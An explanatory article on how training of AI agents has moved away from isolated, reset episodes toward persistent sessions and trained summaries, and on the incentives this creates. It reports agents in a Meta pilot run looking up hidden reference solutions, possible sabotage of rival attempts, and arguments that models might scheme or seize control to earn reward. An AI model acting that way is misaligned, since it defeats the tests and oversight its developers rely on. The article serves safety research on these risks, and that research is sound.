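# The erosion of episode boundaries in the training of AI agents since 2024

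## What an episode is and what resets used to guarantee

In reinforcement learning, a way of training software by trial and reward, an episode is the stretch of behaviour that the training process rewards as one unit. A game of chess is a typical episode. The program plays to the end, receives a score and starts again from the opening position. Developers have usually trained language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, in the same way. The model attempts one task from a fresh start, and a grader scores the attempt. The training software then performs a reset, which wipes the conversation, the files and any notes before the next task.

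Since 2024, developers have loosened this arrangement for agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a command line or a web browser. They now train agents on tasks too long to fit in the model's context window, on writing notes that only a later session will use, and on whole sequences of tasks. An action can therefore earn reward for something that happens after the old episode would have ended. People disagree about whether this only brings training closer to how agents are already used or also gives models an incentive to pursue long-run outcomes.

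### How one reward changes a model

Suppose a coding assistant's developers give it a software repository and a bug report that dates in the European order come out wrong. The assistant reads files, runs commands, edits some code and stops. Hidden tests then pass or fail.

The assistant's policy is its rule for choosing what to do next. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) defines a policy as a function from each state to a probability distribution over actions. Here the state is everything the assistant has read and written so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of one) or, at a coarser level, the next command. A rollout is one recorded attempt at the date bug. The reward is a number, such as 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail.

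Training strengthens or weakens an action according to its return, the total of the rewards that come after it. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, start from the plain sum of rewards up to a final time step. Most versions also include a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks rewards that arrive later:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

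A reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its value when the discount factor γ is 0.99, compared with its full value when γ is 1.

That leaves the problem of credit assignment, or deciding which actions the update should strengthen. Suppose the assistant issued sixty commands, found the faulty line with the twentieth, and wasted ten on the wrong file. It gets one reward at the end, which doesn't distinguish the useful commands from the wasted ones.

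Group-relative training, or GRPO, has a crude solution that works well. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). They had a model answer each mathematics question 64 times, scored every answer, subtracted the group's average score and divided the result by the group's standard deviation. Every token in an answer received the resulting number. If the coding assistant makes eight attempts at the date bug and three pass, the average is 0.375 and the standard deviation about 0.48. Each token in a passing run gets roughly +1.29 and becomes more likely, while each token in a failing run gets roughly −0.77 and becomes less likely. The update therefore reinforces the ten wasted commands in a passing run along with the one that found the bug. The effect on the wasted commands averages out only over many attempts. If all eight attempts pass, every score equals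 the average, so the model learns nothing more from that bug.

The DeepSeek researchers also tried scoring each step of the reasoning separately. Each token was then credited with the sum of the normalised scores for the steps that ended at or after it. In both versions, credit for a result goes only to the tokens that led up to it in the same answer. The method also needs no critic, a second network, typically as large as the model itself, that estimates how well a run is going. By the end of the year DeepSeek was using the method on a major release, as its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes.

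### One task, one reward, then a clean slate

OpenAI set the template for training chatbots with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the process. The training software presents a random customer prompt, the model responds, a second network scores the response by predicting human preferences, and the episode ends. Specialists call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine, where each pull gives one payout and has no effect on the next pull. Lambert describes the same arrangement as standard. One prompt and one completion make a complete episode, the completion doesn't influence which prompt comes next, and developers usually set the discount factor γ to 1 so that every token counts as part of a single action.

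In classical reinforcement learning, discounting gradually reduces the weight of distant rewards, and tasks that never end depend on it to keep the sum of rewards finite. Language-model training mostly dropped the discount. Credit stayed constant from the first token to the last and fell to zero at the episode boundary, so the position of that boundary was the main limit on how far credit could reach.

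Some researchers were already moving the episode boundary in 2024. In *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024), an episode is a whole conversation, the state is the transcript so far, and the only reward comes after the final turn. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) formally defines older preference training as having a horizon of exactly one step. It defines agentic training as having many steps, with an environment that changes in response to each action and rewards that may arrive along the way.

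So the coding assistant's episode grew from one reply to an entire bug fix with dozens of commands, but it still ended with a reset. As late as November 2026, *No Reset*, a study from Meta (Froger, Bettini et al., 2026), described agent training as typically starting each task from a fresh context.

### What the clean slate ruled out

Sutton and Barto define episodes as independent of one another. After the final state, the environment resets to a standard starting state or to a random draw from a standard set of them, so the way one episode ends doesn't affect how the next begins. When the coding assistant starts on Tuesday's bug, the helper script, broken configuration file and mistaken belief about how the repository works from Monday's bug are all gone. The assistant would also gain nothing by spending half of Monday writing documentation for its own future use.

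The reset also erases the agent's discoveries, including ones developers would rather it had not made. Froger and colleagues found this by accident in a pilot run that they excluded from their results. A badly configured container had left the repository's hidden history readable. Agents working through a sequence of tasks learned from the early ones that they could look up the reference solutions there, and by the third task they succeeded every time. Agents never used the exploit when they started each of the same tasks fresh. The pilot was an evaluation that did not update the models' weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned), so it is evidence about what an agent can carry forward within a session. Training that rewarded those runs would presumably have strengthened the habit of looking up solutions.

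Group-relative training also requires isolation between attempts at the same task. Each attempt is scored relative to the group's average, so an attempt could gain by lowering the others' scores. In *Fitness-Seekers*, a Redwood Research essay on the motives that training might select for, Alex Mallen (2026) points out that training would favour such sabotage if a model found a way to do it. Giving each attempt its own copy of the repository prevents attempts from sabotaging each other through shared files.

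Resets never changed the weights, so the assistant retained what it learned from training updates in later episodes, which is the purpose of training. However, resets prevented it from carrying over anything it had deliberately left for itself.

### How people actually use agents

Outside training, nobody resets the conversation or files between tasks. A developer using Claude Code or Codex, the coding assistants from Anthropic and OpenAI, makes one request after another while the conversation grows and files accumulate. Personal agents such as OpenClaw also keep memory between tasks. Froger and colleagues describe an agent that wrote a script to fetch a user's contacts ten at a time, stopping at 130. The script stayed in the home directory, and the agent reused it on later tasks, along with its unstated assumption that nobody has more than 130 contacts.

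This is the mismatch between training and deployment. An assistant that has learned only from isolated tasks has never had to work with what its own earlier work left behind, so it has had no chance to learn which of its scripts to trust, which of its beliefs about a codebase are out of date, or when to check again. The effect on performance varies a good deal between models. The strongest that Froger and colleagues tested lost almost nothing on average in ordinary persistent sessions, but others lost a lot.

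### The episode developers name and the episode training rewards

People were already using the word "episode" in two ways before anyone trained agents in persistent sessions. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith pointed this out in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power, where he needed to separate goals that stay within an episode from goals that extend past it.

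Carlsmith uses "intuitive episode" for whatever natural-seeming unit developers have decided to call an episode and give reward at the end of, such as a game of chess, a conversation with a user, or a bug fix. The "incentivized episode" is the span of time after an action over which training directly pressures the model to care about consequences. In Carlsmith's example, a training run starts on 1 January 2023 and finishes on 1 July. The incentivized episode can then be at most six months long, because no update to the model can have responded to anything that happened more than six months after an action. It can also be much shorter. If every update to a coding assistant depended on test results that came in within an hour, and nothing the assistant did could affect any later result, its incentivized episode would last an hour, however long the run went on.

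None of this determines what goals the model learns. Carlsmith imagines training a model to collect as many gold coins as it can in ten minutes. The model might learn the goal of collecting gold coins for all time, and that goal might still score well. He claims only that a model would not have lost reward by ignoring everything after the tenth minute.

The two kinds of episode often coincide, since developers tend to put the label where the reward and the reset are, but they can differ. In Carlsmith's test case, developers call each day an episode, and each day an agent can take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. The label doesn't determine whether training will teach the agent to give. In experiments with simple agents, that has depended on the learning rule. The two kinds can also differ in ordinary language-model training. A model that learns to predict text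 one token at a time also gets credit, by default, for internal computation that helps with later tokens, so anyone who called a single token an episode would underestimate how far ahead training rewards the model for preparing.

Carlsmith also limits the concept by counting only consequences that occur before an update and influence it, which excludes forecasts. This limit matters for real coding assistants. Suppose a reviewer gives a high score today because she expects the code to be easy to maintain next year. Her forecast affects the reward, but nothing that actually happens next year can alter today's update.

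A commenter on Carlsmith's text on LessWrong objected that the incentivized episode is a confused idea. The commenter argued that developers can know which events do the incentivizing, but cannot know "by definition" what those events incentivize. Developers could reward signs of caring about the distant future, perhaps by using tools that inspect the model's internals, and it would be odd to say that such training puts no direct pressure on the model to care about the distant future. In the commenter's view, the pressure depends on how reliably good performance inside the episode goes with goals that reach outside it, just as keeping a number small also keeps its square small. The commenter proposed the name "incentivizing episode" and held that, strictly speaking, the only period safe by definition is the whole of training.

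Much of this is right. Carlsmith's wording conflates the claim that no later consequence can affect the updates with the claim that training does not push the model to care about later consequences. The second claim does not follow from the first, and no definition can make it follow. Carlsmith partly concedes this. In one of his examples, a company rewards a model now for actions that look likely to raise long-term profit. He grants that if the long-term goal really earns more reward, it is natural to say that training directly pressures the model towards it.

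The commenter also concludes, more broadly, that no unit smaller than the whole training run is useful. That seems wrong to me as a matter of cause and effect.

Training set-ups differ in whether Friday's outcome can alter the update for a command that the assistant issued on Monday. The reach of credit is how far apart a command and an outcome can be with the outcome still able to alter the command's update. Developers can work it out from the training procedure without assuming anything about the model's goals.

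Mallen's definition is easier to apply. He defines an episode as "a set of actions that share reward with the current action", and it need not match a transcript. Suppose the coding assistant fixes the date bug and the developers then ask it to list any shortcuts it took, scoring that list separately for honesty. That single transcript contains two episodes. If twenty copies of the assistant each write one module and receive a single score for the finished program, their twenty transcripts form one episode.

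The definition works best when a single reward arrives at the end, which Mallen describes as standard practice for language models. Every action then has the same return. When several rewards arrive at different times, he notes, "the reward on the episode" no longer has a clear meaning. This is the case for sequences of tasks. If an assistant fixes two bugs in a row, the developers might credit the first fix for both outcomes but the second only for its own. The first fix's reward would then depend on the second fix, but not vice versa, so the extent of the episode would depend on which action one starts from.

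### Four boundaries

Discussions of "long-horizon" training often conflate four boundaries that usually coincided in earlier practice, or at least never had to be distinguished.

| Boundary | What happens there | What can cross it |
|---|---|---|
| End of a context window | The history outgrows the text the model can read at one time, and software replaces it with a short summary (compaction) | The summary, the files, any stored notes and the unfinished task |
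| End of a task | A grader scores the work, or the user moves on to something else | Everything in a persistent session; only the weights after a full reset |
| End of a session | The user or the training software closes the conversation | Files and stored notes, unless someone wipes them |
| End of a training run | The developers stop updating the weights | The finished weights, and whatever the agent has changed in the outside world |

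In experiments by Froger and colleagues, tasks, sessions and context windows had different boundaries. On GAIA2, a benchmark of errands for a personal assistant, agents worked through as many as 20 tasks in a session, and the full history fit in a window of 200,000 tokens without being summarised. On SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of real software issues, sessions ran for up to 40 tasks, and the software had to summarise the history repeatedly. The reset between these tasks was only partial, because the researchers returned the repository to the right starting version before each issue but kept the conversation and the home directory.

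None of the four boundaries determines where credit stops. Developers could keep a session open for forty tasks and reward the assistant's actions in each task only for that task's result. The assistant would then get practice working with its own clutter, but no reward for leaving things tidy. If developers also credited those actions for the results of later tasks, training would reinforce tidying up, along with anything else that raised later scores.

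### Two readings of the change

On one reading, training without resets only fixes a mismatch between how agents are trained and how they are used. Agents already work in persistent sessions, so they should learn in them, and an assistant that rechecks an old script or leaves a useful note is better at its job. Froger and colleagues describe their own work this way. Alex Ray, a researcher who had worked on the Safety Gym training environments, had earlier predicted, with low confidence, that episode boundaries were permeable and would probably become obsolete.

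On the other reading, the resets were also a safeguard, intended or not. As long as resets separated episodes, an agent gained nothing in training from acquiring resources, access or influence that would be useful only after the episode ended. Carlsmith asks whether longer episodes and deliberate training on long tasks change the odds that a model acquires goals extending past the episode. Mallen argues that seizing control becomes a more plausible way to earn reward if a model treats its whole deployment as one episode. The worry does not depend entirely on how training assigns credit for reward. Anders, also writing on LessWrong, suggests that some models may care about reward beyond the current episode before reinforcement learning begins.

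Both readings could be true of the same training run, but they lead to different expectations. If the mismatch explains the whole effect, most of the benefit should come from practice with long and messy histories, even when the reward for each task depends only on that task. If the incentives matter, behaviour should change with how far credit extends across tasks: models should give up reward on the present task when later rewards make up for the loss, and roughly to that extent. If a model kept making such sacrifices for outcomes too distant to affect any update, that would be evidence that training had produced a goal extending beyond the outcomes it could reward.

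## How a learning rule can reward effects past the end of an episode

In Carlsmith's example, each day's agent either takes 1 point for itself or gives 10 points to the next day's agent. An agent that always gives ends up with 10 points a day, while one that always takes gets 1. Whether training finds the better policy depends on which rewards are included in the update for a day's choice and on the kind of learning rule.

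### One point today against ten tomorrow

Group-relative training is a policy-gradient method, so it adjusts the probability of each action directly. In *Branching Policy Optimization* (2026), the update for a language agent is the sum over its steps of ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) · A(sₜ, aₜ). The first factor is the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make the chosen action more likely, and A, the advantage, measures how much better the action did than a baseline.

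Let p be the probability that the agent gives, and suppose that only the day's own reward counts. That reward has two parts: 10 points if yesterday's agent gave, and 1 point if today's agent takes. The inherited 10 points are the same whichever choice the agent makes today, so on average they push p up exactly as much as they push it down. That leaves the single point, which only taking earns. For a policy with one adjustable parameter, passed through the usual S-shaped function to produce p, the average update is proportional to

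−p(1 − p)

This is negative for any p between 0 and 1, so the agent learns to take.

Carlsmith accepted this conclusion but was not sure of it. If the agent cannot tell whether it has inherited a gift, perhaps training reinforces whatever policy tends to produce days with gifts, because those days bring much more reward than expected. For this learner, though, the average update favors taking. With p = ½, the average reward is 5.5. On a day with a gift, taking scores 11 and giving scores 10, which are 5.5 and 4.5 above average. The update reinforces whichever action the agent chose, but it reinforces taking more. On a day without a gift, taking scores 1 and giving scores 0, so the update weakens either action, but it weakens giving more. The average push toward giving is −0.25 on both kinds of day. Chance can still move the agent toward giving for a while, because the gifts add a lot of noise.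 Group-relative training removes that noise if every attempt in a group starts from the same day, because they all inherit the same gift and subtracting the group's average cancels it.

Now let the next day's reward enter the return with weight w. Giving forfeits 1 point and earns 10w, and the average update becomes proportional to

p(1 − p)(10w − 1)

The sign changes at w = 0.1, so the agent learns to take with a weight of 0.05 and to give with a weight of 0.2. An ordinary discount factor of 0.99 per day is far above this threshold, and would make a 10-point gift worth a 1-point sacrifice even if the gift took 229 days to arrive. If the developers instead grouped seven days into one undiscounted episode, an agent that could tell the days apart would learn to give on the first six and take on the seventh.

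### Incentives that are present but hidden

The main experiments on this question predate language-model agents. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies algorithms that change their own future inputs. For example, a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by improving its predictions or by driving away readers who are hard to predict. Developers normally want only the improved predictions.

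The researchers say an incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would come to show the behaviour more often than chance. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually does so. An incentive that is present but not revealed is *hidden*.

In the daily example, there is an incentive to give because givers end up richer. A policy gradient that counts only today's reward hides this incentive, and raising the weight on tomorrow's reward above 0.1 reveals it. A reset that destroyed the gift overnight would remove the incentive rather than hide it. The difference matters because a hidden incentive can reappear when the training algorithm changes, even if the environment and the reward stay the same. Hiding an incentive also doesn't rule out the behaviour. A recommender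 that gains nothing by changing readers' tastes may still change them by accident.

In a realistic task, it is hard to tell whether an incentive is hidden or the learner is too weak to pursue it. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two tiny environments, which they called unit tests after the small checks programmers run on code.

In the supervised-learning test, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so its best guesses are zero. However, if its guess for one of them exceeds 0.5, the other number will be exactly zero in the next round. The distorted guess raises the expected squared error in the current round by at least 0.25, but lowers it in the next round by the other number's variance. A learner fails the test to the extent that it distorts its guess.

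The reinforcement-learning test is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Here the other player is the learner's own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Cooperating takes half a point from the current round and adds a full point to the next, so a policy gradient method should learn to cooperate when the next round has a weight above 0.5. The researchers set the discount factor to zero, so the learner should optimize only the current round's reward. Defecting counts as a pass because a learner that ignores future rewards has no incentive to manipulate its own later inputs.

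The ordinary learners passed both tests almost every time. They were stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of fitting a predictor, and REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, run with a discount factor of zero.

### Why Q-learning sometimes cooperates

Q-learning instead keeps an estimate of each action's value and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. With a discount of zero and no view of the previous move, the learner in this test could compare only its average reward so far from cooperating with its average reward so far from defecting. It chose the action with the higher average, except on a tenth of its moves, when it chose at random.

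The previous move was the learner's own, and the learner tends to repeat its moves. If the previous move were instead equally likely to be cooperation or defection, cooperating would average −½ and defecting 0, so the learner would defect.

Suppose the learner is in a run of cooperation. Nearly every cooperative move follows another one and earns 0, so the average for cooperating stays a little below zero. Now and then the learner defects at random and usually earns ½, which raises the average for defecting. Eventually defecting has the higher average and the learner switches. Its first defection earns ½, but the next ones follow defections and earn −½ each. Since the learner is now defecting on almost every move, that average falls quickly, while the average for cooperating hardly changes because the learner rarely cooperates. Once defecting has the lower average again, the learner goes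 back to cooperating, loses 1 point on the first move and starts another cooperative run.

In the runs that failed the test, both averages stayed around −0.07. Constant cooperation would bring 0 per round and constant defection −½, so an overall average of −0.07 corresponds to cooperating about 86 per cent of the time. This is consistent with the plots that Carlsmith reproduced, in which the cooperating agents cooperated almost 90 per cent of the time.

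The result is fragile, though. Only 10 of 30 runs ended in mostly cooperative play, even though Krueger and colleagues chose starting conditions that favored cooperation. They gave the learner one invented memory of a defection that had gone badly and set the starting state as if it had just cooperated. Without this kind of start, the learner always ended up defecting. Cooperation persisted when they extended some runs from 3,000 rounds to 50,000, but they did not prove that it would last forever.

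A later theoretical paper, Banchio and Mantegazza's *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022), explains the mechanism better than the original experiment did. It studies two Q-learners that play a prisoner's dilemma against each other without memory of past moves. The learners explore independently, but their estimates become correlated and they drift into cooperating and defecting together, an effect the paper calls "spontaneous coupling". For learners that start with identical estimates, the paper derives a threshold exploration rate. Above it, both learners always settle on defection. Below it, some starting estimates lead to cooperation at least half the time and others to defection, which would explain why the starting conditions mattered so much in the earlier experiment.

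If cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the other player's by b, that critical rate is 1 − √(c/b), regardless of the discount factor. For the payoffs in the unit test, it is about 0.29. The experimenters used an exploration rate of 0.1, well inside the range where cooperation is possible. The comparison is only approximate because the formula is for two players, while the unit test has a single player facing its own past. Banchio and Mantegazza also showed that the effect disappears in learners that update every action's estimate at the same speed, because it depends on old information about rarely tried actions.

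Bell, Linsefors and colleagues proved a related limit on this family of learners in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. Such a learner can converge to a policy only if every action it chooses is optimal given that policy. Steady cooperation fails this condition because defecting earns more when the learner has cooperated in the past. Cooperation can therefore continue only as a cycle that never settles, which is how it appeared in the experiments.

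Cooperation is less surprising when the learner can see the past and values future rewards. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) covers learners that remember the previous moves and have a discount factor of 0.6. Cooperating can be an ordinary long-run strategy for these learners, so it is weak evidence of hidden incentives.

### An outer loop that copies the winners

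A learner that passes the test by itself can still fail it when training also selects among learners. Krueger and colleagues showed this with population-based training, running populations of 10 to 1,000 learners side by side. After every interval of T steps, the method ranks the learners by their reward on the last step, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and slightly changes settings such as the learning rate. Each learner's own updates still had a discount of zero, but learners in large populations often ended up cooperating. The effect was stronger with shorter intervals, which allow more rounds of copying.

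The longer horizon partly explains this. If the interval is several steps long, a learner that cooperated on the second-to-last step starts the last one with an extra point. The ranking therefore rewards a move that the learner's own update penalised.

That explanation can't be complete, because cooperation also appeared when T was 1 and the ranking covered a single round. The researchers described a case with five learners that all cooperate and earn 0. One of them switches to defecting, earns ½ and ranks first, so the outer loop copies it over another learner. In the next round the original defector earns −½, because its own last move was to defect. The new copy earns ½ and ranks first, because it has taken over an environment where the last move was to cooperate. The outer loop then copies it over the lowest scorer, which is the original defector, so defection spreads no further. If one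 carries the example a round further, both defectors earn −½ while the three cooperators still earn 0, and the outer loop starts replacing defectors with cooperators.

A learner's policy is correlated with the state of its environment. Cooperators mostly live in environments where someone has recently cooperated, and this correlation affects selection on results. It doesn't affect a policy gradient, whose average update depends only on the difference that today's choice makes. In the daily example, habitual givers collect 10 points a day and habitual takers collect 1. A giver that becomes a taker gets 11 points for one day and 1 on every day after that, so ranking the agents later would favor the givers.

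Two control experiments separated these explanations. The first replaced population-based training with an outer policy gradient that maximised total reward over the last T steps, and cooperation appeared only when T was above 1. The second used Q-learning, which had no outer loop but could still pick up the correlation between its present and previous moves. Either mechanism was enough to make a supposedly short-sighted learner fail.

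Carlsmith describes a cruder outer loop, in an example he credits to Mark Xu. A thousand agents each play 100 games of StarCraft, learning as they go, and the developers keep whichever does best in the last game. If an agent could sacrifice earlier games to do better in the last one, this selection would favour doing so. He thinks such loops may exert much weaker pressure than gradient descent, which seems right for a single choice, because picking one agent out of a thousand conveys at most about ten bits of information. Population-based training is a stronger case because it repeatedly copies the weights themselves during training.

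### Rotating learners between environments

The proposed remedy was context swapping, which runs N learners in N copies of the environment and moves every learner to a different copy after each step. In the daily example, the agent's 10 points would then go to a rival. Under population-based training, this would also hurt the agent, because the points improve the rival's rank and make the agent more likely to be overwritten.

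In both unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of the ordinary learners, and all 30 Q-learning runs passed. The main exception was a population of 10 with an interval of one step, where learners still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. The method also assumes that the copies do not influence one another.

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step the simulation draws a user, choosing loyal types more often. A small neural network predicts which article the user will click and puts one at the top. The user's loyalty then rises or falls with their interest in that article, and their interest in its topic always increases. The audience therefore changes whatever the recommender does, so they tested whether population-based training makes it change more.

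Over 20 trials with populations of 20 learners, selection on accuracy every ten steps made accuracy rise faster. It also made the mix of users and their interests shift faster, and interests moved further overall. A single type of user typically dominated after a few hundred steps. Better recommenders might cause more drift simply because they are better, so drift was also compared at equal accuracy. Selection was then associated with more drift only above about 60 per cent accuracy, and with less drift at low accuracy. This pattern held as long as the audience began roughly evenly mixed and its make-up changed faster than individual users' interests.

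Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the drift here. Without population-based training, it mainly slowed learning. The researchers attribute this to the copies diverging, so that the best recommendations in one are no longer the best in another. That is a serious limitation for agents with persistent sessions, which are often meant to learn the particulars of one codebase or user.

### What carries over to language models

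Developers of language-model agents usually throw the environment away after each attempt, which is a stronger measure than swapping. *Sandman* (2026) describes a system for doing this, with data from 122 production training runs on software issues. Each attempt gets a sandbox, an isolated environment built from the task's stored image. The trainer extracts the agent's code changes, tests them in a separate sandbox and then releases both sandboxes. In *ME-VLM* (2026), attempts at the same task start from equivalent snapshots, and the trainer discards or resets each environment afterwards. If the isolation is complete, the agent has no incentive to leave something for the next attempt, so developers don't have to depend on the learning rule to hide that incentive.

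Keeping the isolation complete takes work. At DeepSeek, agents build training environments on the same infrastructure where other agents later train. According to *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), the company gives builders and trainees separate accounts and deletes leftover data so that reference answers do not end up in the finished environment. *CUA-Sandbox* (2026) saves time by reusing running software across attempts, which is safe only if its developers have identified everything an attempt can change. *Belayer* (2026), a system for recovering from crashes during training, assumes that agents cannot write outside their sandbox, which would be false if they could write to a shared disk or a remote service.

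A leak alone would not teach a model to prepare for later attempts. Training would immediately reward later attempts for using whatever they found, as with the reference solutions in Meta's discarded pilot. But under a policy gradient, the attempt that left the material behind gains nothing unless the later reward counts toward its own return. If eight attempts in the same group shared a live environment, helping another attempt could even lower the helper's reward relative to the group average. An agent that gave up 1 point so that another attempt gained 10 would raise that average by about 1.1 while its own reward fell by 1.

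This protection does not stop next-token training from rewarding a model for preparing for later tokens in the same context window. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* explains that credit for this preparation travels back through the attention connections between tokens.

The closest counterpart to population-based training is selection among checkpoints, the saved versions of a model. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats this as part of "developer iteration", in which companies test a model on signals kept out of training, decide whether to deploy it, and change the training if they dislike the result. This adds a selection pressure that isn't in the reward function. It can remove models that pursue reward in ways the developers dislike, but it can also favour models that are good at looking acceptable.

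Whether choosing between checkpoints reveals an incentive to invest in later tasks depends on how developers run the tests. If every checkpoint starts its evaluation in a clean environment, nothing it arranged during training can raise its score except through its weights. If developers compare checkpoints by their total score over a forty-task session, they will favour one that puts in effort early to do better later, even if each training update counted only the current task. The pressure would probably be mild, since Krueger and colleagues needed large populations and frequent copying to produce their clearest failures, and a developer comparing a handful of checkpoints has neither.

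The numbers from the unit tests do not transfer to language models. One learner in the tests had a single adjustable parameter, another had two running averages, and neither could observe its situation. Q-learning's failure also depends on averaging rewards by action, which the policy-gradient updates in group-relative training do not do. A language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about games and cooperation, and might give away the 10 points on the first day without any training on the game.

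Krueger later proposed trying the test on language models, in *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*. The test evaluates learning algorithms, so a finished model first has to be told its goal. If a prompt stated the goal, the result would depend on the prompt's wording. Krueger preferred to fine-tune the model inside the game with a discount factor of zero, and would take persistent cooperation as "fairly strong evidence that the system is malign". A commenter replied that the model might only be imitating an agent that plans ahead. The model may also have been trained on the original paper and recognise the test.

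A model may also keep cooperating only because it never tried defecting, and this explanation has to be ruled out. If it cooperates in every attempt from the start, group-relative training has no differences between attempts to learn from. The model could then cooperate indefinitely, even under a rule that would have taught it to defect if it had ever tried.

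## Rewarding work that outlasts the context window

In the daily example, the agent learned to give points away only when the next day's reward counted towards its update. Developers have since built something similar within single tasks. When an agent's history outgrows its context window, the agent writes a summary and continues in a new window that contains little else. A good summary brings no benefit until that next window, so training can improve summaries only if later reward counts towards the update for the window in which the agent wrote the summary.

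### From single answers to thousands of steps

In 2024, the DeepSeek researchers were rewarding single answers to mathematics questions. By September 2025, *Scaling LLM Multi-turn RL with End-to-end Summarization-based Context Management* (Lu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) described tasks that take dozens or even hundreds of rounds of tool use before one final answer. That November, OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) introduced a coding model that had worked on tasks for more than 24 hours in OpenAI's own evaluations. In March 2026, Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) described a coding agent, trained for use in Cursor's code editor, that might make hundreds of tool calls on a long task. A few months later, The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons* reported that Zhipu AI, a Chinese company also known as Z.ai, had aimed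 its new model at coding jobs that take several hours and thousands of steps.

Not all of these lengths come from rewarded runs. OpenAI observed its 24 hours in evaluations, and the announcement gives no length for the training tasks. The research groups that publish their limits trained on much shorter attempts, of a few hundred thousand tokens at most. Cursor says it picked harder tasks more often in the later stages of training, judging difficulty partly by how many turns and how much reasoning the attempts took. The tasks in its internal benchmark, which come from its engineers' real sessions, more than doubled in size between the first version and the third. The median task involves changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two public benchmarks.

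Context windows have grown too, with limits of a million tokens for both GPT-5.4, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, and GLM-5.2. But Cassano and Rush, in *Training Composer for longer horizons*, observe that agents' histories are growing faster than context windows. A bigger window also takes a long time to fill, and Lu and colleagues point to evidence that models reason and follow instructions less well in very long contexts.

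### Composer's summaries

Before compaction became part of training, the harness (the software that runs the agent) usually prompted a model for a summary or dropped the oldest text when the context window filled up. Both methods could lose a fact the agent needed. Cursor made summarising part of training with Composer 1.5 and kept it for Composer 2.

Cassano and Rush, who work at Cursor, describe how Composer summarizes its own context during a task. When the context reaches a fixed length, the harness inserts a request for a summary. Composer reasons in a scratch space about what to keep, then writes a condensed context. It continues with the summary, the state of its plan, the remaining tasks and a count of earlier summaries. On hard problems it often repeats this process several times.

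A training attempt is therefore a chain of generations linked by summaries. The attempt earns one final reward, which the trainer applies to every token Composer produced in the chain. If the coding assistant fixes the date bug in its third window, the update makes its first search, its two summaries and its final edit more likely. If it fails because the first summary left out the name of the faulty file, the update makes that summary less likely, along with everything else in the chain. In the terms of the daily example, the next window's reward has a weight of 1, so the incentive to prepare for that window is fully revealed.

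Besides test results, Cursor grades code for succinctness and good engineering practice, rewards style and communication, and penalises habits such as writing a to-do list and not finishing it. It also subtracts a penalty for effort, computed from tokens, tool calls and turns. This penalty grows more slowly the longer an attempt runs, so an extra step adds more to the penalty in a quick fix than in a job of several hundred calls.

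Cursor's system can also load new weights in the middle of an attempt to keep the later tokens close to the current policy. The model that reads a summary may then be a slightly later version of the model that wrote it. The same final reward still applies to tokens from both versions.

Cassano and Rush compared the trained summaries with a highly tuned alternative on hard software tasks. The alternative used a prompt of several thousand tokens, with nearly a dozen sections on what to preserve, and its summaries averaged more than 5,000 tokens. Composer's prompt contained little more than a request to summarise the conversation, and its summaries averaged about 1,000 tokens. With compaction at either 40,000 or 80,000 tokens, the trained summaries halved the error from compaction and used a fifth of the tokens. Cursor measured this on its own benchmark, and the reduction applies only to the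 error that compaction causes, not to all failed tasks.

Their main example is a task from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work. The agent receives the source code of the video game Doom and has to build it for MIPS processors, so that the game runs in a supplied simulator and writes each frame to an image file. An early research version of Composer solved this in 170 turns, reducing more than 100,000 tokens of history to about 1,000 along the way.

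In the published summary, under a heading about what was still broken and left "for the next assistant", Composer recorded that no image had ever appeared and that the program ended in its abort routine after about 627 million instructions. It listed finding out what had called that routine as the first task. It also noted that its change to the simulator, which returned zero for memory reads outside the valid range, could hide bugs. The next assistant was Composer itself, with less in its context. When this happens in training, a single reward covers both writing the summary and the work that follows, so a frank list of faults is rewarded if it helps that work succeed.

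### One gradient for the whole chain

Lu and colleagues had set out the mathematics of such chains in 2025, along with a training method called SUPO. When the history passes a threshold, the software prompts the model to summarize it, and the next context consists of the original task and that summary. SUPO treats writing the summary like any other action the model takes.

The probability of a whole attempt is a product. It contains the probability of everything the model wrote, summaries included, and the probability of every response from the tools. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The terms for the tools' responses drop out of the gradient, because those responses depend on what the model wrote and not directly on its weights. The gradient of the expected reward is therefore

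E[ R · Σᵢ Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | cₜ) ]

Here i runs over the windows, t runs over the actions in each window, cₜ is the text the model could read at that moment, and R is the final reward. Compaction changes cₜ but not R, so a summary from the first window has the same multiplier as the answer in the last.

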